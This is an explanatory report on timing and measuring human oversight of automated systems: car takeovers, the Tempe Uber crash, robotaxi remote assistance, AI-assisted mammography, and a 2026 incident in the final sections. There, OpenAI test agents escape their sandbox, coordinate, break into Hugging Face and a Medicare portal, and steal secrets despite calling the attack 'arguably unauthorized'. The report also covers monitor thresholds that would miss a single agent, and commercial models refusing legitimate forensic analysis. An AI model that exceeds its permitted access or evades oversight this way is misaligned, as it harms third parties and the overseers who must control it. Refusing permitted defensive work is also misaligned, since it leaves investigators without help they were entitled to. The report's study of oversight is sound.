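The regulation requires the car's built-in displays to switch off other content when the demand begins. This should help a driver who is watching a film on the dashboard, but it doesn't affect a handheld phone or tablet, which delays a takeover far more than a hands-free task does.

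At 130 km/h a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, and it has to handle anything that happens on the way. If the driver never responds, the car should therefore stop rather than crash, although stopping on a motorway is dangerous too. A moving car has no harmless way to do nothing, unlike an office agent, which can refuse to act when it can't reach its supervisor.

A manufacturer should report how many transition demands end in an automatic stop, because an average takeover time leaves them out.

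### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary. Uber required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera that faced the operator.

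| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still with no collision predicted | Looking down |
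| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator has taken over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

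A log running from the alert to the turn of the wheel would show a takeover time of 0.18 seconds, far shorter than any average in the meta-analysis, but only because the operator had already looked up. Her response came almost 5.6 seconds after the first detection, too late to have any effect.

The time available was even shorter because the car also needed room to brake. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. From 44 mph, it would need roughly 21 or 22 metres to stop. At that speed it covered the distance in 1.1 seconds, so full braking had to begin at least 1.1 seconds before the impact. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have needed the alert about 3.8 seconds before the impact, when the system was still predicting that the object would stay out of the car's way.

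Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause was meant to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over, but no sound alerted her when it began. It used up one of the 1.2 seconds that remained. Even after the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to reduce the speed of an impact.

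The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that investigators put the available time at two to four seconds, less than the 5.6 seconds that the sensors had. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* quotes the investigators' explanation that drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane, so even an attentive operator might not have seen Herzberg when the system did.

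Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate oversight and described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works.

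Uber had removed the second employee from each car, which left the remaining one with more to do. The company could have discovered the distraction by watching recordings from the camera inside the car, but it rarely watched them.

An automatic system could have done more than the operator in the time available. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving the car. In Volvo's simulations, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, which is slightly less time than an average takeover needs. The emergency brake came on 1.4 seconds before impact and, with no action from the driver, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. In the other three, the car hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

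After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's systems available while its own software was driving. It also let that software brake as hard as its limits allow when a crash is unavoidable.

### Driverless cars that ask for advice

Nobody inside a driverless taxi watches the road. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, which is far too few for live monitoring. Instead, a car contacts a worker when it needs help, much as a coding agent stops to ask a question. For example, a car that meets an unusual road closure might send its camera images to a worker, who confirms the car's plan or suggests another path.

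In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their workers help automated cars from a distance. Most of the companies insist that the remote worker only advises and the car decides. The table combines information from their letters with the delays reported in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Can a remote worker move the car? |
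|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 overseas | Only by prompting a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph |

The seventh company, Zoox, gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds. Waymo said that it had never used the 2 mph prompt outside training.

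Markey's office considers the differences in delay a safety risk and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. That figure applies when the remote person is steering, because a car at 30 mph travels about 4 metres in that time, which matters a great deal in a bend. The same delay doesn't matter if the car has stopped to wait for advice. The office acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay makes remote advice dangerous.

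When a remote worker advises a car, most of the delay is the time the worker takes to respond. Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time to review the situation, and that the car usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. Waymo didn't say in the letter how long the slowest answers take or how often a car has to stop and wait.

Those waits could become much longer when many cars need help at once. If a power cut switched off a city's traffic lights and 5% of Waymo's fleet needed advice, there would be 70 workers for 150 cars, and some of those workers might not be trained for that kind of request. An average wait measured on ordinary days wouldn't show how long cars would wait during such an outage.

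The companies have also planned for cases where nobody answers. Aurora (2026) says that its trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's and Nuro's cars are designed to bring themselves to a safe state if they lose the connection. As with the UN regulation's automatic stop, a missing answer should then delay the journey without causing deaths, provided that the vehicle can find a safe place without help.

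A remote worker's wrong answer may be more dangerous than a late one. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore unsafe advice. But according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the worker and the car's own check can both fail at once. A company could measure how well that check works by planting unsafe suggestions in a simulator and counting how many the car rejects.

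The letters describe different ways of keeping workers alert. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. The letters from May Mobility, Aurora, Motional, Nuro and Tesla don't report how many errors the staff make, or whether they make more at the end of a shift.

No company disclosed how often its workers help. For Waymo, staffing gives a rough upper limit on that rate. The company provides 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 workers could give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or three and a half per trip. Workers therefore can't be guiding the cars constantly, but they could be answering twice per trip or once every hundred trips.

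Senator Markey planned a bill that would set standards for delay, location and qualifications and require companies to report on their remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

### What disengagements per mile can show

The best-known measure for test cars with a person at the wheel is the number of disengagements per mile. A disengagement occurs when the software hands over control or the driver takes it. Like the override rate, this measure depends on the driver as well as the software.

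Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles, and each company's software makes 10 mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. The first company's drivers prevent all 10 crashes and also take over 40 times as a precaution. The second company's drivers prevent only five and never take over otherwise.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 50 | 5 |
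| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Crashes | 0 | 5 |

The second company looks ten times better when measured by miles per disengagement. A company could improve this figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, or by testing on emptier roads.

The count also gives every disengagement the same weight. The Tempe test drive had two. In the first, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later without trouble. In the second, the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

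A falling count of disengagements is more informative if the company keeps its routes, conditions and instructions to drivers unchanged. The company can also replay each disengagement in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done without the driver. The number of prevented crashes per mile would be more useful than the raw count, but it would still leave out mistakes the driver missed that happened to do no harm.

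California's Department of Motor Vehicles made disengagements a prominent measure by requiring companies that test automated cars on public roads to report them, along with mileage, every year. In 2025 it proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports on more specific events, such as system failures and cars that become stuck. California's figures from different years may not be comparable if the rules changed or if a company moved its driving from test permits to a commercial service, which the annual disengagement reports don't cover.

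A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its requests for remote help are the nearest equivalent to a takeover. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software because most of them resolve without a person's help. That objection is fair, but Waymo could address it by publishing how many requests per 1,000 miles needed a person's advice, how long the slowest 1% waited for a response, and how often the car rejected the advice or had to stop without it.

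## Breast cancer screening: letting software choose which scans two doctors read

Radiologists usually read screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays, after the woman has gone home. A day's delay seldom matters, so a screening programme has time to get a second opinion on every scan. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could choose which scans need a second opinion.

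### Ordinary double reading

In most organised screening programmes in Europe, two radiologists assess each mammogram. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, if either finds it suspicious, the case usually goes to consensus or arbitration. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists meet to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader there can see the first reader's assessment, so the two opinions aren't independent.

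In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first report on MASAI, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 scans. At 50 scans an hour, the speed they assume, the second radiologist works for about 45 hours to find one extra cancer. Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to read every scan twice comfortably.

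### How MASAI allocated the readers

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The supplier had calibrated the program to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10.

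The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scans scored 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the unmarked scan. They were told to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The radiologists still made every recall decision, and they recalled only 39% of that group.

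Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group by score.

| Score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 scans an hour, one radiologist needs about 100 hours to find a cancer among the scans that scored 1 to 7, and 17 minutes among those that scored 10. A second reading is more useful for the 10s. The score estimates only how likely cancer is, whereas learning to defer would also factor in which cancers radiologists tend to overlook. The table leaves out the cancers that the radiologists missed, so it can't show that one reader is enough for the low scores.

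### More cancers from fewer readings

The results for all the women come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last column compares the rates in the two groups.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
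| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Precision of recalls | 30.5% | 25.5% | 1.19 (1.04–1.37) |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. At 50 readings an hour, the 48,444 readings they avoided would have taken about 970 hours. Nobody measured the actual time saved, and a reading with scores and marks may take more or less time than one without.

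### What cancers between screenings reveal

The number of cancers found doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. It can also rise without helping anyone, for instance if the software draws attention to tumours that would never have caused symptoms. MASAI's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. Women with these cancers generally have a worse prognosis than women whose cancer is found at screening.

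An interval cancer isn't always a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. But random assignment should have given both MASAI groups similar numbers of invisible or fast-growing tumours, so comparing them is still a fair test of the reading.

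Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 with ordinary double reading (1.42 to 2.15). The ratio is 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18), so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading leads to at most 20% more interval cancers, but it did not show that AI reduces them.

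ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% difference, 82 cancers against 93, as a reduction caused by AI. The claim in its title has a similar weakness. There were 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without, but a rough 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08, so this difference could also be due to chance.

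Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The AI group may have had more cancers to begin with, by chance. If it didn't, most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or not at all. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers (early cancers that haven't invaded the surrounding tissue), which is reassuring because these are the most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

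These cancers also affect the share of known cancers found at screening, which rose from 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) to 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%). The AI group had 65 more known cancers. If screening had found those 65 and interval cancers had stayed at 93, the share would still have risen to 78%, so more than half of the improvement doesn't depend on a fall in interval cancers. The next screening round should help explain the rest of the difference, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the software mainly brought diagnoses forward.

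### Choosing the readers and showing them the marks

MASAI can't separate the effect of choosing which scans two radiologists read from the effect of showing them the score and the marks, because the AI group got all three. Lång and colleagues combined them deliberately, expecting a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer.

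No scan in the AI group routinely had more readers than it would have had in the other group, and most had one fewer. Having fewer readers is unlikely to explain the 29% increase in cancers found. The increase probably came from what the radiologists saw or were told, or from putting the high-risk scans in a separate list, which may have made radiologists more alert.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the list and the AI information separately. Three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with scores and marks from a different program. They worked in pairs and discussed any scan that either reader had flagged. The researchers also had the original radiologists' decisions from ordinary screening.

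| | Cancers caught | Healthy women wrongly recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| List with 50% cancers, no AI | 81% | 33% |
| Same list, with AI | 75% | 14% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the list and lowered their threshold. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the bell-curve assumption used earlier, lowering the threshold enough to catch 81% of cancers would have raised false positives to about 6%, not 33%. The study's radiologists also had no earlier scans or medical histories to consult, and a wrong recall had no consequences for a patient.

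Adding AI had the opposite effect to the cancer-rich list. It moved the radiologists' results closer to the program's, which the researchers had set to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The program's marks may therefore raise the catch rate of readers who flag few scans and lower that of readers who already flag many. The size of these effects doesn't carry over to MASAI, where about 7% of the women with a score of 10 had cancer.

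A trial with four groups could separate the two effects. For half of the women, two radiologists would read every scan, and for the other half, the AI's score would decide whether one or two did. Within each half, the radiologists would see the AI's information for a random half of the scans. If the two changes don't influence each other, the trial would need no more women than MASAI, since every woman counts towards both comparisons. It would need far more women to detect whether seeing the AI's information matters more when there is only one reader.

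### When the AI is wrong

In the same reader study, the radiologists missed 39 cancers with AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed. The first and second readers changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear after seeing the AI's information, and 57 of those women had cancer. They changed only six readings from clear to suspicious. They were most easily swayed when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue. Some readings would have changed anyway on a second look, but the study had no group that read the scans twice without AI to measure how many.

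The balance would be better in ordinary screening, where nearly all suspicious readings are false alarms. Most changes to "clear" would therefore be correct, though this doesn't help women whose cancer the program overlooks.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an experiment that also tracked where the readers looked. Their median catch rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no prompt. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that the missing prompt affected what they noticed as well as how they judged it. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that the EDPS cites, also found that wrong suggestions do harm. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that less experienced radiologists are more susceptible.

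This matters for MASAI because scans with scores of 1 to 7 had no marks and only one reader. Lång and colleagues concluded in 2023 that automation bias had done no apparent harm, since false positives hadn't increased. False positives can show whether radiologists follow wrong marks (too much compliance), but not whether they trust a wrong low score (too much reliance). The interval cancer results are a better test of over-reliance, and they make a large harm from it unlikely. Lång and colleagues also warn that reliance on the AI may grow over time, which a 20-month trial could easily miss.

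### Clearing scans that no radiologist reads

Radiologists may not need to read the low-scoring scans at all. If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7 among MASAI's first 40,000 women, there would have been about 81% fewer readings than with double reading, instead of 44% fewer. Screening would have missed up to 6 of the 244 cancers. By the earlier estimate, each of those took about 100 hours to find, roughly twice as long as an extra cancer found by ordinary double reading.

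*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* examined this design on Norwegian scans from 2004 to 2021. A program identified the 70% of scans that looked least suspicious. These contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1.8%), or one for every 6,700 scans that nobody would have read. For 12 of the 107, both radiologists had rated their suspicion above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the program would have cleared some cancers that two people had noticed.

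The cleared scans also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). Two radiologists had already missed these, so clearing the scans would not have left those women worse off, but it would have removed the chance for a better-informed radiologist to find some of the cancers.

This study shows which past scans the program would have cleared, but not how radiologists would have read the remaining 30%. Cancer would be about three times as common in those scans, and the reader study suggests that people make different decisions when cancer is more common in the scans they read.

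The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD provides prospective evidence on a related design. Scans above the program's threshold went to a consensus meeting of two radiologists, according to Hernström and colleagues. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09). The trial compared both methods on the same women, so radiologists still read the scans of those whom the program would have cleared.

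MASAI has stronger evidence for its own design because the women in its AI group actually depended on the reduced reading, and the researchers followed them for two years. It also kept a person responsible for every scan, which Lång and colleagues consider legally safer. Some women were recalled because they had reported a lump or another symptom, and a program that clears scans by image alone would need a separate way to handle such women.

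Random checks would seldom reveal mistakes this rare, so a programme that clears scans unread would have to wait for interval cancers.

### Why screening is easier to test than most oversight

Researchers can wait for later diagnoses because a cancer registry records them whether or not anyone found the scan suspicious. They can therefore count missed cancers among the scans that had only one reader, whereas the refund shop never learns about most errors in the refunds it doesn't check. The count may still be incomplete, because a slow-growing cancer can stay hidden for more than two years.

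The timing of screening also makes comparisons easier. Women attend by appointment every one and a half to two years, so the workload is fairly predictable and a change in the number of alerts is less likely to distort the comparison. A scan can wait for a second reader or a meeting without the harm that an hour's delay may cause in sepsis, so researchers can compare the quality of decisions without also having to test whether each one came within minutes. Each scan also leads to the same choice, whether or not to recall the woman, while a coding agent's next command may depend on the previous one.

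Even under these conditions, the trial needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in misses, because interval cancers are rare. A company that wants equally strong evidence about rare agent errors would need a similar number of cases and a reliable way to find the errors later.

The interval cancer results also took years. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published them in January 2026, when there was already a newer version of Transpara. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, the newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both. The MASAI researchers plan to keep the trial's mammograms so they can run updated programs on them. This can show how a new version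 would score the scans, but radiologists would have to use it to find out how it changes their decisions.

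## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: how long detection and response took

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Almost six days after the attack ended, OpenAI's security software raised the alert that led to its discovery. No central registry records what agents do to other companies' computers, so the timeline has to come from the two companies' own logs.

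The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to its technical report, published in August, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI.

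### From the break-in to the public announcement

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's report, except for the time of the agents' last action, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a second-hand account of a report by Hugging Face.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | They obtain the first secrets from a Hugging Face server |
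| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Their last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
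| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI took 8 days and 7 hours to detect a problem, counting from the first theft of secrets, or 11 and a half days counting from when the agents reached the internet. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, took another 12 to 36 hours, a range because OpenAI gives the day but not the hour. OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day, nine days after the break-in.

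The alert on 19 July concerned later activity by agents inside OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

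The two companies had spoken earlier without making the connection. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server at some point, but it is unclear whether they had found it by 17 July.

Wijk and colleagues can't confirm how quickly OpenAI responded, because OpenAI's investigation and planned changes were outside their scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

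Even the times of the agents' actions are uncertain. Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents took control of a program that another company's customer was running. OpenAI dates their first confirmed full control of it to 11:34 on 9 July, but according to noze's account they were running commands with full control from 04:01. This difference of seven and a half hours is minor when detection takes a week, but it would matter a lot to a team that aims to respond within an hour.

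### How security teams would time this response

Many large companies have a security operations centre, a team that watches their systems for attacks. These teams commonly report a mean time to detect, from the start of an intrusion to its discovery, and a mean time to respond, from discovery to containment. Some teams measure response time to a different event, and in this case the choice of event changes the result from hours to days.

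| If the response ends when OpenAI... | Time from the alert |
|---|---|
| begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| reports all runs of the research model's family shut down (23 July) | About 4 days |
| stops all training and use of the main research model (25 July) | About 6 days |
| shuts down one more version that it had overlooked (29 July) | About 10 days |

The first figure is the most useful for judging what people could still prevent. By 12:03 on 19 July, nobody could undo the theft at Hugging Face, but the agents were still active inside OpenAI. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Stopping the runs within an hour of the alert would have prevented both. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours after the agents created it.

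The agents' activity had already fallen sharply a week earlier, after many of their runs ended early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so the decline wasn't due to a response by its staff.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's two publications from 26 August identify who received three of those signs.

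| Date | What people saw | Who saw it | What followed | Time left before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An internal team | Leaders handling the July incident were unaware of the messages' significance | About six weeks |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | Security responders | They traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | About two weeks |
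| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken over an internal server | Incident responders | They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July | Five days |

The alert on 27 June came no more than 28 hours after the agents first gained administrator access to the server. Responders did not discover that access until 5 July, almost nine days after the agents gained it. The detection time therefore depends on whether detection means receiving an alert or understanding it.

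Both alerts led to an investigation, so a compliance rate that counts opened alerts would be 100%. Responders rebuilt the server and had it back online less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. But they had not resolved why agents were attacking it, and the agents reached the internet again 47 hours later.

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so scanning a network could seem normal. The alert was correct, but it had a harmless-looking explanation. Security teams see many such alerts because administrators and testing tools often behave like intruders. A team that labels them all "false positives" can't tell a faulty detector from one that correctly reports activity the company allows. The useful question here was whether the agents had permission to scan that part of the network.

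Alert fatigue may have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't report how many other alerts its responders were handling that day, or how many were false. The late-May observation suggests a problem that fewer alerts wouldn't have solved. People had noticed the behaviour, but those who later decided whether to resume testing hadn't learned why it mattered.

### What Hugging Face could still stop

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion between 43 and 58 hours after the agents obtained the first secrets, and contained the attack by 14:14 the same day. The disclosure does not make clear how long containment took after detection.

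People had much less time to prevent some harms than others. The agents shared the first stolen credentials with each other within 26 minutes, too fast for most teams to intervene. It took them another 11 hours to run a command on a Hugging Face server, and six and a half more to gain administrator access to several groups of servers. All of this happened on a Saturday, and someone who responded to a warning that morning might have prevented everything after the initial theft. By Monday, the agents had completed 91% of the actions that noze counts from 11 July onwards.

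According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools registered the activity, but nobody raised its priority in time or connected the separate signals. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort real threats from what it calls the daily noise, and credits this system with eventually revealing the attack. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had been a weak point.

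Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial language models, but they refused because their safety filters misclassified the investigators as attackers. It then switched to an open model on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, rather than the days it says such work would usually take. A company that plans to rely on AI during an emergency should test beforehand whether the model will accept this kind of material.

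Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI named its models as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The delay in identifying the source did less harm to Hugging Face, which had already cut the agents' access, than to OpenAI, where related agents kept working until 19 July.

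### The Medicare portal

In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September. Detection therefore took 44 to 74 days and notification another 10 to 40, for a total of 84 days. During that time, the government could not use OpenAI's information to investigate or protect the portal.

Before August, OpenAI might have needed a better monitor to shorten the detection delay, but to shorten the notification delay that followed, it only had to decide whom to tell and when. In the Hugging Face case, that step took less than a day after OpenAI made the connection.

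### The monitoring that OpenAI then announced

Many agents had described what they were doing in their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored this text mainly in its employees' use of coding agents, and much less in research tests like ExploitGym.

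People couldn't have read it all themselves. The main message board alone received an average of about nine messages and files a minute, and even Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI is therefore extending automatic monitoring to training and testing, with the aim of covering every run in which a model can use tools. The new procedure works as follows:

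- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
- If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, much as a car stops when its driver ignores a takeover request.

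The pause rule is the most important change because it makes stopping the default in doubtful cases. On 27 June, staff let the run continue although they knew the activity was real. Under the new rule, they should have paused it, unless they considered network scanning a normal part of a hacking test and closed the alert as false. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which should make that interpretation harder to justify.

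The first 30 minutes begin when the monitor flags the activity, not when the activity begins. A monitor that takes a week to detect an attack could still meet the target, so OpenAI would have to report detection delay separately.

OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert even 24 hours before would have given the team ample time to pause the tests, but it could still have come more than two days after the agents reached the internet. The claim also tests the monitoring on a known case, since OpenAI improved its techniques specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour while studying the incident. OpenAI didn't publish a false positive rate with the claim, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless runs the same system would interrupt.

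Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale even small error rates would matter. Suppose a monitor checks 20,000 harmless runs and wrongly flags 1% of them. If each flag pages someone who spends 30 minutes on it, the 200 false alarms take 100 hours of work. At 0.1%, they take 10 hours. Staff who face 200 such pages will either pause research constantly or get into the habit of declaring alerts false, and that habit would defeat the purpose of the rule.

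Combining flags from many runs could avoid much of this work. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 and catches 10% of the agents that take part in an attack. In a batch of 20,000 runs, it would raise two false flags on average. If 1,200 agents joined an attack, it would raise about 120 correct ones. OpenAI could page someone only when at least 10 runs in a batch are flagged, which would happen by chance in about one of every 20,000 such batches if the errors were independent. But the page would arrive only after about 100 agents had joined in, and a single dangerous agent would probably never trigger it, so severe actions by one agent would still need their own alert.

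OpenAI is also adding programs that regularly test whether its security controls work. These resemble the planted threats at airports, but they would need to test the responders as well as the controls. For example, OpenAI could stage an unauthorised network scan during a hacking test and measure how long someone takes to pause the run. It could repeat the exercise on a Saturday night and in a week with many false alarms.

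The incident in a training run on 20 September is a less artificial check because it happened after OpenAI had announced the new procedure. Judging it requires knowing when the activity began, when the monitor flagged it and when the run stopped. If the teams met both 30-minute targets, the run should have stopped within about an hour of the flag, unless they had shown that the alert was false.

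## The EU AI Act: what the law requires of human oversight and what can be scored

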